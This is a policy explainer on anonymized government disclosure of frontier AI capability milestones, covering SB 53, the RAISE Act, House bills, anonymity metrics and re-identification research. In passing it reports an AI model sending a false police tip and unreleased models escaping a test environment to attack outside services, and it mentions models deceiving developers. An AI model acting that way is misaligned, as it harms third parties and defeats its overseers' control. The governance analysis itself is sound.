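# Can a government publish frontier AI capability milestones without revealing which lab reached them?

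## What an anonymized capability disclosure is

An anonymized capability disclosure is a public statement that an AI system has reached a stated level of ability, made without naming the company behind it. A government office, here called the publishing body, would normally make the statement after receiving confidential reports from AI companies and deciding how much of them to make public. No American law yet provides for exactly this kind of statement, though several laws and bills come close. The UK AI Security Institute has published aggregated results of its own tests.

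The companies concerned are the frontier labs, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines among the leading American ones. Legislators prefer to define these companies by thresholds rather than list them by name. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

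Outsiders can test the models a lab sells but not the ones it keeps for its own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) defines internally deployed models as those that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems on which the lab trains its models. The definition includes models that customers can also use, but the hard case for disclosure is a model that nobody outside the lab has used. Anthropic's Mythos was such a model for a time. Staff used it widely during the later stages of its development, and the public learned of its jump in cyber capabilities before release because Anthropic chose to announce it. An anonymized disclosure is meant for cases where a lab has told only a government about such a jump.

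A capability milestone is a level of ability defined before any system reaches it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rulebook, which sets a threshold at AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". AI systems would then be doing so much of the research that progress ran at twice its earlier speed. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer, working as an assistant, would have done in 2024. A lab could meet one of these thresholds without meeting the other. A publishing body therefore needs its own wording, and if it borrowed Anthropic's, readers would infer that Anthropic was the lab. Its statement might read, "In the third quarter of 2026, an AI developer's internal systems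 doubled the speed of its AI research."

### The fact, the date and the name

A statement like that can reveal that a system has reached the milestone, when it did, and which lab built it. A publishing body can release any of these facts without the others, and different readers need different ones.

Many of the people who have to prepare for a new AI capability don't need to know which lab reached it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a coordinator inside the U.S. government collect reports of capabilities that could be used for attack or defence, and pass the important ones to agencies and firms able to respond before the public hears of them. In one of its worked examples, a model is found before release to be skilled at cyber offence, and government and developers use that skill to help protect critical infrastructure. The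 coordinator needs the lab's name to arrange this, but an engineer who has to patch a power company's software more quickly than before needs to know only that such a model exists.

Dates are harder to define because a single event can have several. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. A milestone could similarly be dated to when a system first had the ability, when the lab noticed, when the lab reported it, or when the government published it. Forecasters want the earliest of these dates, which the publishing body is least likely to know.

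The lab's name matters most to people who might make decisions about a particular company, such as investors, customers, courts and other AI labs. The name is also harder to withhold than the date. A reader who knows that only one lab had a powerful new model in September can work out the name from the date.

### Arguments over the name

Some of the case for withholding the name comes from people who want labs to disclose more. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a lab divides its computing power, or which family a model belongs to, could reveal its research strategy to competitors, including a new training run well before release. They would give such details to auditors and regulators and publish only high-level summaries. The strength of this trade-secret argument depends on what is being published. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of fourteen measures of AI R&D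 automation (the use of AI to do AI research and development). They rate the distribution of computing power "high" and scores on tests of AI research ability "low", since a lab that does well will probably advertise the result. A bare milestone looks more like a test score than a compute budget. Most of the sensitive information is in the evidence behind it, which the publishing body can withhold whether or not it names the lab.

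Disclosure could also encourage labs to race. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. Anonymity does little to prevent this, because competitors would still learn that the milestone can be reached, which is probably the larger part of the incentive. Naming the lab would also tell them whom to copy and whose staff to hire. If they are already going as fast as they can, neither the news nor the name would change much. They may also know already, because firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about "capabilities of concern" under an agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement and adds that details of its use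 are unclear.

Naming the lab would also show thieves where to look. The Institute for Progress expects a lab's research advances and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to grow more valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival companies as automation proceeds. Being named would add little danger for a lab that spy services already watch, but it could add a great deal for a smaller lab that has pulled ahead unnoticed.

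The most important argument for a publishing body to consider is that anonymity may make labs more willing to report. Hoefer points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives to telling the government about dangerous capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* included anonymized reporting for this reason, to protect developers' reputations. A legal duty to report, backed by fines, weakens the argument but doesn't remove it, because a lab still decides how hard to look for a capability and how plainly to describe what it finds.

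By contrast, the Institute for Progress argues that specific companies' efforts to automate AI research are of "extraordinary public interest", enough to outweigh commercial sensitivity. It worries partly that a widening gap between the models a company uses and the models everyone else can buy could give that company a large economic advantage, or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Citizens who learn only that "a developer" has such an advantage do not know which company's board to question. The institute wants labs to publish this information voluntarily rather than under a legal duty, would confine public mandates to risk management, and makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

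Public disclosures also help hold labs accountable. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures let outsiders check a lab's later claims against its earlier ones, and that labs may improve their practices to look better than their competitors. An anonymized disclosure loses both benefits and is harder to verify. Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent parties corroborate the figures. Outsiders cannot do this without knowing which lab the figures describe, so they must rely entirely on the publishing body.

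Much of this disagreement depends on how people would use the information. The lab's name adds little when the response is general, such as patching software or paying for biological defences. When the response must target one company, whoever is responding needs the name. An inspector can learn it privately from the publishing body, but a customer or a voter cannot.

### What existing laws and bills provide

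Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad legal requirement in the United States for labs to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but a capability discovered in testing is not a cybersecurity incident. The following schemes are the closest to an anonymized capability disclosure.

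| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | What labs report | Deadline | Report to legislators or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days; every three months | Anonymized and aggregated, incidents only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incidents | 72 hours | Annual report on AI safety |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Capabilities and incidents | 7 days | Notice to congressional leaders; no public summary |
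| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | 72 hours; every three months | Anonymized and aggregated, incidents only |
| Chan and colleagues | Proposal | Measures of AI R&D automation | None | Possibly industry-wide aggregates |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of these that also provides for an anonymized report. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The report to the Office must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from California's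 Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request. The Office or the Attorney General may still share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

From 1 January 2027 the Office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws prohibit, but these exclusions do not cover a developer's reputation. Only the word "anonymized" protects the developer's name, and the section does not define it. No clause sets a minimum number of incidents or developers below which the Office should withhold a figure. The report could cover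 few of either, since the Office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even one that sends no reports to California. Because the report is annual, news of an incident can be a year old when it appears.

The larger gap is that the yearly report covers only incidents. Large developers must separately send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A dangerous new ability in an unreleased model would most likely appear in these summaries, but they are confidential and also exempt from records requests, and the yearly report doesn't include them. SB 53's coverage of incidents is also narrow. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress,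 neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

California does not appear to have explained how it will anonymize the yearly report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for its reporting portal, describes the confidential submission of incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no anonymization method for the yearly report. The state's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the first yearly report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed as of August 2026.

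New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law, and its reporting duty also concerns incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 aligned the act with SB 53 and gave rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). An incident report contains the same four items as in California, which IRMI lists. Unlike California, New York has a 72-hour deadline and a dedicated office that will publish an annual report on AI safety, both highlighted in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. That office opened registration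 for large developers in November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Only one of the bills would make labs report capabilities themselves. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Despite its title, the bill covers abilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations or the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Anthropic's two-years-in-one milestone would very likely qualify. The developer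 would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, with a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues.

The Secretary would then inform ten people in Congress, the party leaders and committee chairs, within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing. That clause does not require the Secretary to remove the developer's name. The public would get no summary, and the reports would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. To encourage candour, the bill would bar plaintiffs from using a report as evidence against the lab that filed it. It would also bar governments from using the report to regulate the lab or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Anyone who obtained the same facts independently could still use them. These limits address the fear of lawsuits fairly well, but they would not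 protect a lab's reputation if one of the ten offices leaked.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, returns to California's model. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines these as tampering with or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that shows materially greater danger. The definition does not cover a model reaching a new level of ability. Large developers would also send confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally every three months. By 1 January 2028 and every year after, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President an "anonymized and aggregated" account of incidents, with exclusions much like California's.

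Two other provisions of the bill affect anonymity. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers, which would show readers of the anonymized report which companies it might describe. A developer deploying a new model would also have to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments under its own name, subject to redactions. The public would learn about dangerous abilities in released models and who made them, while the same abilities in a model kept in-house would stay in the confidential summaries.

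Neither the Moran bill nor the Obernolte bill is law, and if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting obligations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, through a clause aimed at laws such as SB 53 and RAISE. California's anonymized report could then lose its source material soon after the state begins publishing it.

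The executive branch has acted on incidents without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and three agencies published voluntary practices for cases in which a model crosses the limits its operator set. Hoefer reports that the practices include channels for sharing near-misses with the government. The practices cover what a model did, so a lab could follow them faithfully without disclosing what its newest model can do.

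Chan and colleagues come closest to proposing a public, pooled measure of progress inside the labs. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates", and name four promising candidates: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Most of these track how far labs have handed research over to AI, which is related to a capability milestone but distinct from it. They also don't specify whether the public or only officials would see the aggregates.

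Aggregates of this sort can hide the milestone as well as the lab. Suppose five labs of equal size each spend 60 percent of their research budget on computing, and one of them automates so much that its share rises to 90 percent. The industry figure rises from 60 to 66 percent, which readers could attribute to more expensive chips. But each lab has either reached a milestone or not, so a publishing body can pool the labs' answers only by counting them, and a count of "one of five" leaves readers with only five labs to consider.

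## Counting the labs that could have reached the milestone

A reader could count five candidate labs, nine, or effectively only one, depending on how they draw up the list, since no official list exists. In late 2026 they could start from the legal definitions of a frontier developer, the labs that let governments test their models, or public rankings of models, and each would give a different count.

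### Drawing up the list

California's SB 53 has the most precise legal test now in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the computing threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training). A company that passes this test is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind therefore qualifies through Google's revenue, regardless of its own sales. A well-funded independent lab with no product could train a model above the threshold without qualifying as large. Legislators first set the revenue test at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State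 Assembly.

The size test matters because only large developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use. If a publishing body based a milestone statement on those summaries, informed readers would rule out the smaller labs. The FRONTIER Act would create a third, narrower category of "very large" developers. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, such a developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Only these companies would undergo assessments by licensed outside verifiers, so a milestone discovered in such an assessment would point to one of them.

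Companies do not always publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated which models exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It examined the well-known developers first, then searched benchmarks and leaderboards for models from lesser-known labs that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. A list based on a fixed legal threshold tends to grow because training runs get bigger every year. In a separate forecast, Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. A lab that passes a fixed threshold may still be far from reaching a new milestone.

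The list of candidates is shorter if it includes only labs with testing agreements. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models since 2024, bringing the total to five labs, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Meta was the last major American developer that had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, and it does not appear to have signed since. If CAISI announced that a model it had tested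 before release had reached a milestone, readers could rule out Meta. They would need a different list for a British announcement. Microsoft also has an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, which it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

The voluntary accord that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers a different group. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire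 external auditors by 31 December. A milestone found in one of those audits would have been reached by one of these six companies.

| Company | U.S. testing agreement | Signed the September accord | Among the leading labs named by the Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
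| Meta | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | None reported | Yes | No |
| SSI | None reported | No | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | None reported | No | Yes |

Nine companies appear in the table, but only four appear in every column. A publishing body that wanted to sound reassuring could say that "one of nine" companies reached the milestone, but a sceptical reader would consider those four first.

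The federal government also has a list that outsiders cannot reconstruct. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies measure the cyber abilities of AI models against a classified threshold, and the government asks participating developers for early access to any model that passes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order does not publicly define these "covered frontier models". The secrecy probably protects the labs very little, because a reader who cannot see which models passed will think of the labs known for strong cyber models.

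Rankings give the reader a better idea of which labs could have reached this particular milestone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". A reader can narrow that group by adapting the leaderboard search described above to find the public test that most resembles the milestone, then keeping the labs whose latest models score near the top. This method misses models that a lab keeps for its own staff, so the lab in fourth place on the leaderboard could have the best model internally. Rankings also include Chinese labs, which would be unlikely to send confidential reports to an American agency, so including them lengthens the list without making it harder to guess which lab reported.

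### When one lab leads the field

The more specific a milestone is, the fewer labs could plausibly have reached it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which The Next Web describes as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. If the government had announced a month later that an unnamed developer's internal system had gone further, the developer could in principle have been any of the five labs with testing agreements, but most readers would have thought of Anthropic.

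If the same announcement had been about the automation of AI research, readers would have suspected at least two labs. The Institute for Progress notes that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Microsoft would still be a possibility, but few people would guess it. The publishing body can make more labs plausible by describing the milestone more vaguely ("an advanced cyber capability"), but this tells defenders less about what to prepare for.

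### Why the number of names overstates the protection

The most familiar way to measure this kind of protection is to count the labs that a statement could describe. Latanya Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) set out the idea for releases of records about individual people, such as hospital patients. A release is k-anonymous if each person's record is indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. A statement that fits four labs equally well therefore has k = 4, though a reader may have a better than one-in-four chance of picking the right one.

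That conclusion holds only if the reader has no reason to suspect one lab more than another. Sweeney's definition concerns what the release contains, but readers of an AI announcement already know a great deal. After the Mythos announcement, k for a cyber milestone would still have been five.

A better measure starts from the probability a reader assigns to each lab being the one responsible, given the statement and everything else the reader knows. If the statement concerns exactly one lab, these probabilities add up to 100 percent. They differ between readers and change as clues such as a product launch appear.

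Suppose an outside reader assigns four hypothetical labs, A to D, probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of being the one that reached the milestone. If the reader's judgement is sound, their best guess, A, will be right 40 percent of the time. If all four labs were equally likely, any guess would be right 25 percent of the time.

The largest probability ignores how the rest is spread out. Two papers from 2002 on anonymous messaging systems proposed a measure that takes in the whole distribution: *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, by Andrei Serjantov and George Danezis, and *Towards Measuring Anonymity*, by Claudia Díaz and colleagues. Both use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

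H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of lab i, and the answer comes out in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a choice among four equally likely labs has two. For labs A to D, the sum is

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of 1.85 gives the effective number of candidates, about 3.6. The reader is as uncertain as if there were 3.6 equally likely labs. This is only slightly below four because the most likely lab has a probability of just 40 percent. If lab A instead had a probability of 85 percent and the other three had 5 percent each, there would still be four candidates, but the effective number would be 1.8.

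A publishing body also gains little by adding unlikely companies to the list. If it persuades readers to consider five more, each with a 1 percent probability, the probabilities of the original four shrink in proportion. The number of names rises from four to nine, but the effective number rises only from 3.6 to 4.5, and lab A's probability falls only from 40 percent to 38 percent.

Díaz and her colleagues then divided the entropy by its maximum for that number of candidates, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is convenient for comparing messaging systems of different sizes but would mislead here, because it measures how evenly readers spread their suspicion rather than how many labs they suspect. Labs A to D score 0.92. The padding lowers the score to 0.68, although it leaves the reader slightly less certain which lab reached the milestone. Two labs at 50 percent each would score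 1, even though each has only one fellow suspect.

Even the effective number can hide a strong favourite. Four labs at 25 percent each have an effective number of 4, and so do five labs where one has 50 percent and the others have 12.5 percent each. But a reader who guesses the most likely lab will be right twice as often in the second case. A publishing body should therefore also calculate the largest probability. If it can use only one figure, it should use that one, because it is the figure a lab's executives will care about.

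### What a rival can work out

Unlike the public, each lab that reads the announcement knows whether it is about itself. If A reached the milestone, B can rule itself out. The remaining probabilities were 40 percent for A and 20 and 10 percent for the other two labs, which add up to 70, so B now puts A at 40/70, or 57 percent. The table shows what each reader believes when A reached the milestone, assuming that the rivals otherwise know only what the public knows.

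| Lab | Outside reader | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% | 50% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 37.5% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 29% | 0% | 22% |
| D | 10% | 14% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

B learns the most because the public suspected it more than any lab except A. With only two candidates, the lab that hadn't reached the milestone would immediately know that the other had. Statistical offices commonly want at least three contributors behind a published figure for much the same reason.

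Rivals can also share information. If B and C privately tell each other that they are not responsible, both put the probability that A is responsible at 80 percent, and if D joins them, all three know it is A. Such an exchange is plausible, since some of the largest labs already have an agreement for sharing information about worrying capabilities. This weakens the case for anonymity as a way to protect trade secrets, because the competitors A most wants to hide from are the readers best able to identify it.

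This assumes that only one lab has reached the milestone. If B has also reached it and told the government but not the public, B cannot tell whether the government is describing A, B or both, so it learns much less. The publishing body would then need a probability for each combination of labs, because the labs' separate probabilities could add up to more than 100 percent. Assuming a single lab is a reasonable starting point for a new milestone, but probably not a year later.

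### What should count as anonymous

A government that has these numbers must still decide how much uncertainty is enough. *Crowds* (1998), Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin's paper on a system for anonymous web browsing, describes several degrees of anonymity. A person is "beyond suspicion" if they are no more likely than anyone else to have sent a message. "Probable innocence" requires only that the person is no more likely to have sent it than not, and "possible innocence" requires a real chance that somebody else did. Frontier labs can rarely be beyond suspicion, because readers already consider some labs more likely than others to reach a milestone before the government publishes anything. A publishing body could adopt the two weaker degrees as standards with little change.

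One standard is a ceiling, say 50 percent, on the probability that readers can assign to any one lab, which corresponds to probable innocence. Another is deniability, which corresponds to possible innocence and requires that readers still see at least, say, a 5 percent chance that some other lab reached the milestone. Any statement that meets the 50 percent ceiling also meets this second standard.

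A third standard limits how much the disclosure can change a reader's probability that a given lab has reached the milestone, for example by allowing it at most to double. Applying this standard requires an estimate of what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose the reader in our example had thought it 90 percent likely that one of the four labs had already reached the milestone. The announcement would then raise A's probability from 36 percent to 40 percent. If the reader had thought it only 25 percent likely, A's probability would have quadrupled from 10 percent to 40 percent.

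| Situation | Likeliest lab, before and after | Ceiling of 50% | At most doubled | 5% chance of another lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs A to D, milestone expected | 36% → 40% | Met | Met | Met |
| Labs A to D, milestone a surprise | 10% → 40% | Met | Broken | Met |
| One clear leader, milestone expected | 85% → 90% | Broken | Met | Met |
| One overwhelming leader, milestone expected | 97% → 98% | Broken | Met | Broken |

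The limit on change would stop the government from publishing surprising news, which the public most needs, while allowing it to confirm what everyone suspects. A publishing body could fix this by measuring change from what readers would believe if they knew only that some lab had reached the milestone. The limit would then apply to whatever the date, the field and the wording add. This is a fair test of whether the government has been careless, but it does little to protect the clear leader in the table, because readers would already think it 90 percent likely that this lab had reached the milestone.

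Deniability would matter in court, or to a newspaper that wants confirmation before it prints a name. It is weak protection against investors, who may trade on a 60 percent probability that a particular lab reached the milestone.

The ceiling comes closest to what most people mean by "anonymous", but it is the hardest to guarantee because it depends on what readers already know. It also has to specify which readers it applies to. In the four-lab example, an outside reader's confidence in any one lab stays below 50 percent, while C's reaches exactly 50 percent and B's exceeds it. Even if the labs are equally likely, a 50 percent ceiling that holds against rivals requires at least three labs.

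The publishing body must apply whatever ceiling it picks to every candidate, not just to the lab that reached the milestone. One reason is fairness. If D reached the milestone, D is well hidden at 10 percent, while A, which did nothing, attracts the most suspicion. The other reason is that a rule that depends on which lab is responsible partly reveals which lab it is. Suppose the body publishes only when the responsible lab's probability is below 35 percent. A reader who knows this rule and sees an announcement can eliminate A, which raises B's probability from 30 percent to 50.

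## How outsiders work out which lab it was

Readers who want to identify the lab behind an anonymized disclosure can combine weak clues until one candidate stands out. They first list the candidate labs and give each a probability, such as the 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent that the outside reader gave labs A to D. They then collect side information, which is anything they know from elsewhere that makes one lab more likely than another, such as a product launch, a job advert, an employee's post or the date on which the government published. They judge how strongly each clue points to each lab, multiply these judgements together, and look for evidence that would confirm or refute the answer.

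### Multiplying the clues

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, or how much more probable it is if one lab is responsible than if another is. Suppose that shortly before the announcement, a newspaper reports that lab A's newest unreleased model has surprised the lab's engineers. A reader might give such a story a 50 percent chance of appearing if A had reached the milestone and a 25 percent chance if any other lab had, a ratio of 2 to 1 in A's favour. A week later, A cuts the number of employees who can use the model. The reader might put the chance of this at 60 percent if A is responsible and 20 percent if it isn't, a ratio of 3 to 1.

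The reader multiplies A's share by 2 and then by 3, leaves the other shares alone, and rescales all the shares so that they add up to 100 percent again.

| Lab | Before the clues | After the newspaper story | After the cut in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| D | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Two clues raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that Lab A reached the milestone from 40 to 80 percent, though no careful editor would name a lab based on them. Lab B knows that it didn't reach the milestone, so its estimate for Lab A starts at 57 percent and rises to 89 percent.

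Multiplying is valid only if the clues are independent. If Lab A cut access because the newspaper story embarrassed it, it would have done so whether or not it had reached the milestone, and the reader's estimate should have stayed at 57 percent. Similarly, five articles that rely on the same anonymous source count as one clue.

A clue is also worthless if it fits every lab equally well. An advert for biosecurity specialists at A is weak evidence if B, C and D are hiring them too. A reader who suspects A and searches only for news about A will find plenty of it and become too confident. Looking for facts that would clear A as well helps to correct this. For example, the probability that A reached the milestone would fall almost to zero if A had no new model running in the quarter that the government described.

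### What researchers have done with anonymous records

There have been too few disclosures to measure how often this reasoning succeeds against labs. Computer scientists have measured how often it succeeds on records about people, in a field they call re-identification. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used summary data from the 1990 census to estimate that 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million people, shared their combination of five-digit postcode, birth date and sex with nobody else. The figure fell to 53 percent when the postcode was replaced with the town, and to 18 percent when it was replaced with the county.

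Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It had 54,805 names, but two sexes, five postcodes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, so most voters probably had a combination that no one else on the list shared. Hospital records released without names often included sex, postcode and birth date too, so anyone with both the list and the records could match a diagnosis to a voter's name and address. Sweeney calls a set of facts that can identify people this way a quasi-identifier.

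Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got a somewhat lower figure, 63 percent. To name someone whose details are unique, an attacker also needs a second list that has the person on it. Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test in which Sweeney's team tried to name 579 volunteers who had given their DNA data, postcode, birth date and sex to a research project. The team named 241, or 42 percent, and the project confirmed that nearly all of the names were right.

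Longer records are easier to match, even when the attacker gets some of the facts wrong. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) studied how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. The paper's program scored every record by how closely it matched what the attacker knew, giving extra weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if that record scored well above the second best.

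An attacker with eight film ratings and their rough dates could single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. If the dates were accurate to within three days, two ratings were enough to single out 68 percent. Two ratings without dates were not enough, but an attacker who knew six out of eight less popular films could still single out 84 percent.

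Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on real people, taking the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and looking for the same people in the Netflix data. They found two, each of whom matched one Netflix subscriber's record far better than any other. They identified one mainly from the ratings and the other mainly from the dates. They call this a proof of concept because such a small sample cannot show how many IMDb users are at risk.

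Publishers often try to protect people by blurring the data. The Netflix program handles errors added by the publisher just as it handles mistakes in the attacker's knowledge, and it still works with a fair amount of either. Blurring also did little to protect phone records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined fifteen months of location data for one and a half million people. Four points, each giving the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Making the places and times coarser reduced that share only as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Data ten times as coarse would therefore still single out about four-fifths as many people, and data a thousand times as coarse about half as many.

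*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, a later paper from de Montjoye's group, reports that adding more people to a dataset doesn't do much to prevent re-identification either.

### From millions of people to a handful of labs

Identifying a lab takes far less information than identifying a person. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that postcode, sex and birth date together carry about 29.7 bits, slightly more than it takes to pick out one American. Picking out one of four equally likely labs takes 2 bits. Clues too vague to help identify a hospital patient, such as "the company is probably in San Francisco", can rule out half of the labs. The attacker also doesn't have to buy a voter list, because the names of the frontier labs are already public.

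In both settings, rare facts make identification easier than common ones do. A subscriber who has rated an obscure horror film is easier to identify than one who has rated a blockbuster, and a lab that has reached a milestone in an unusual area is easier to identify than one whose model writes good software. Both kinds of publisher also have trouble predicting what readers know. Sweeney could list three dangerous data fields in advance, but Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that any fact becomes an identifier once the attacker knows it.

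Making the details less precise should protect a lab's identity much more than it protected the phone users in de Montjoye's data. A phone record contains hundreds of places and times, so it stays distinctive even after heavy blurring. A capability disclosure may be one sentence long, and deleting a benchmark's name from it could remove most of the information that would help a reader identify the lab.

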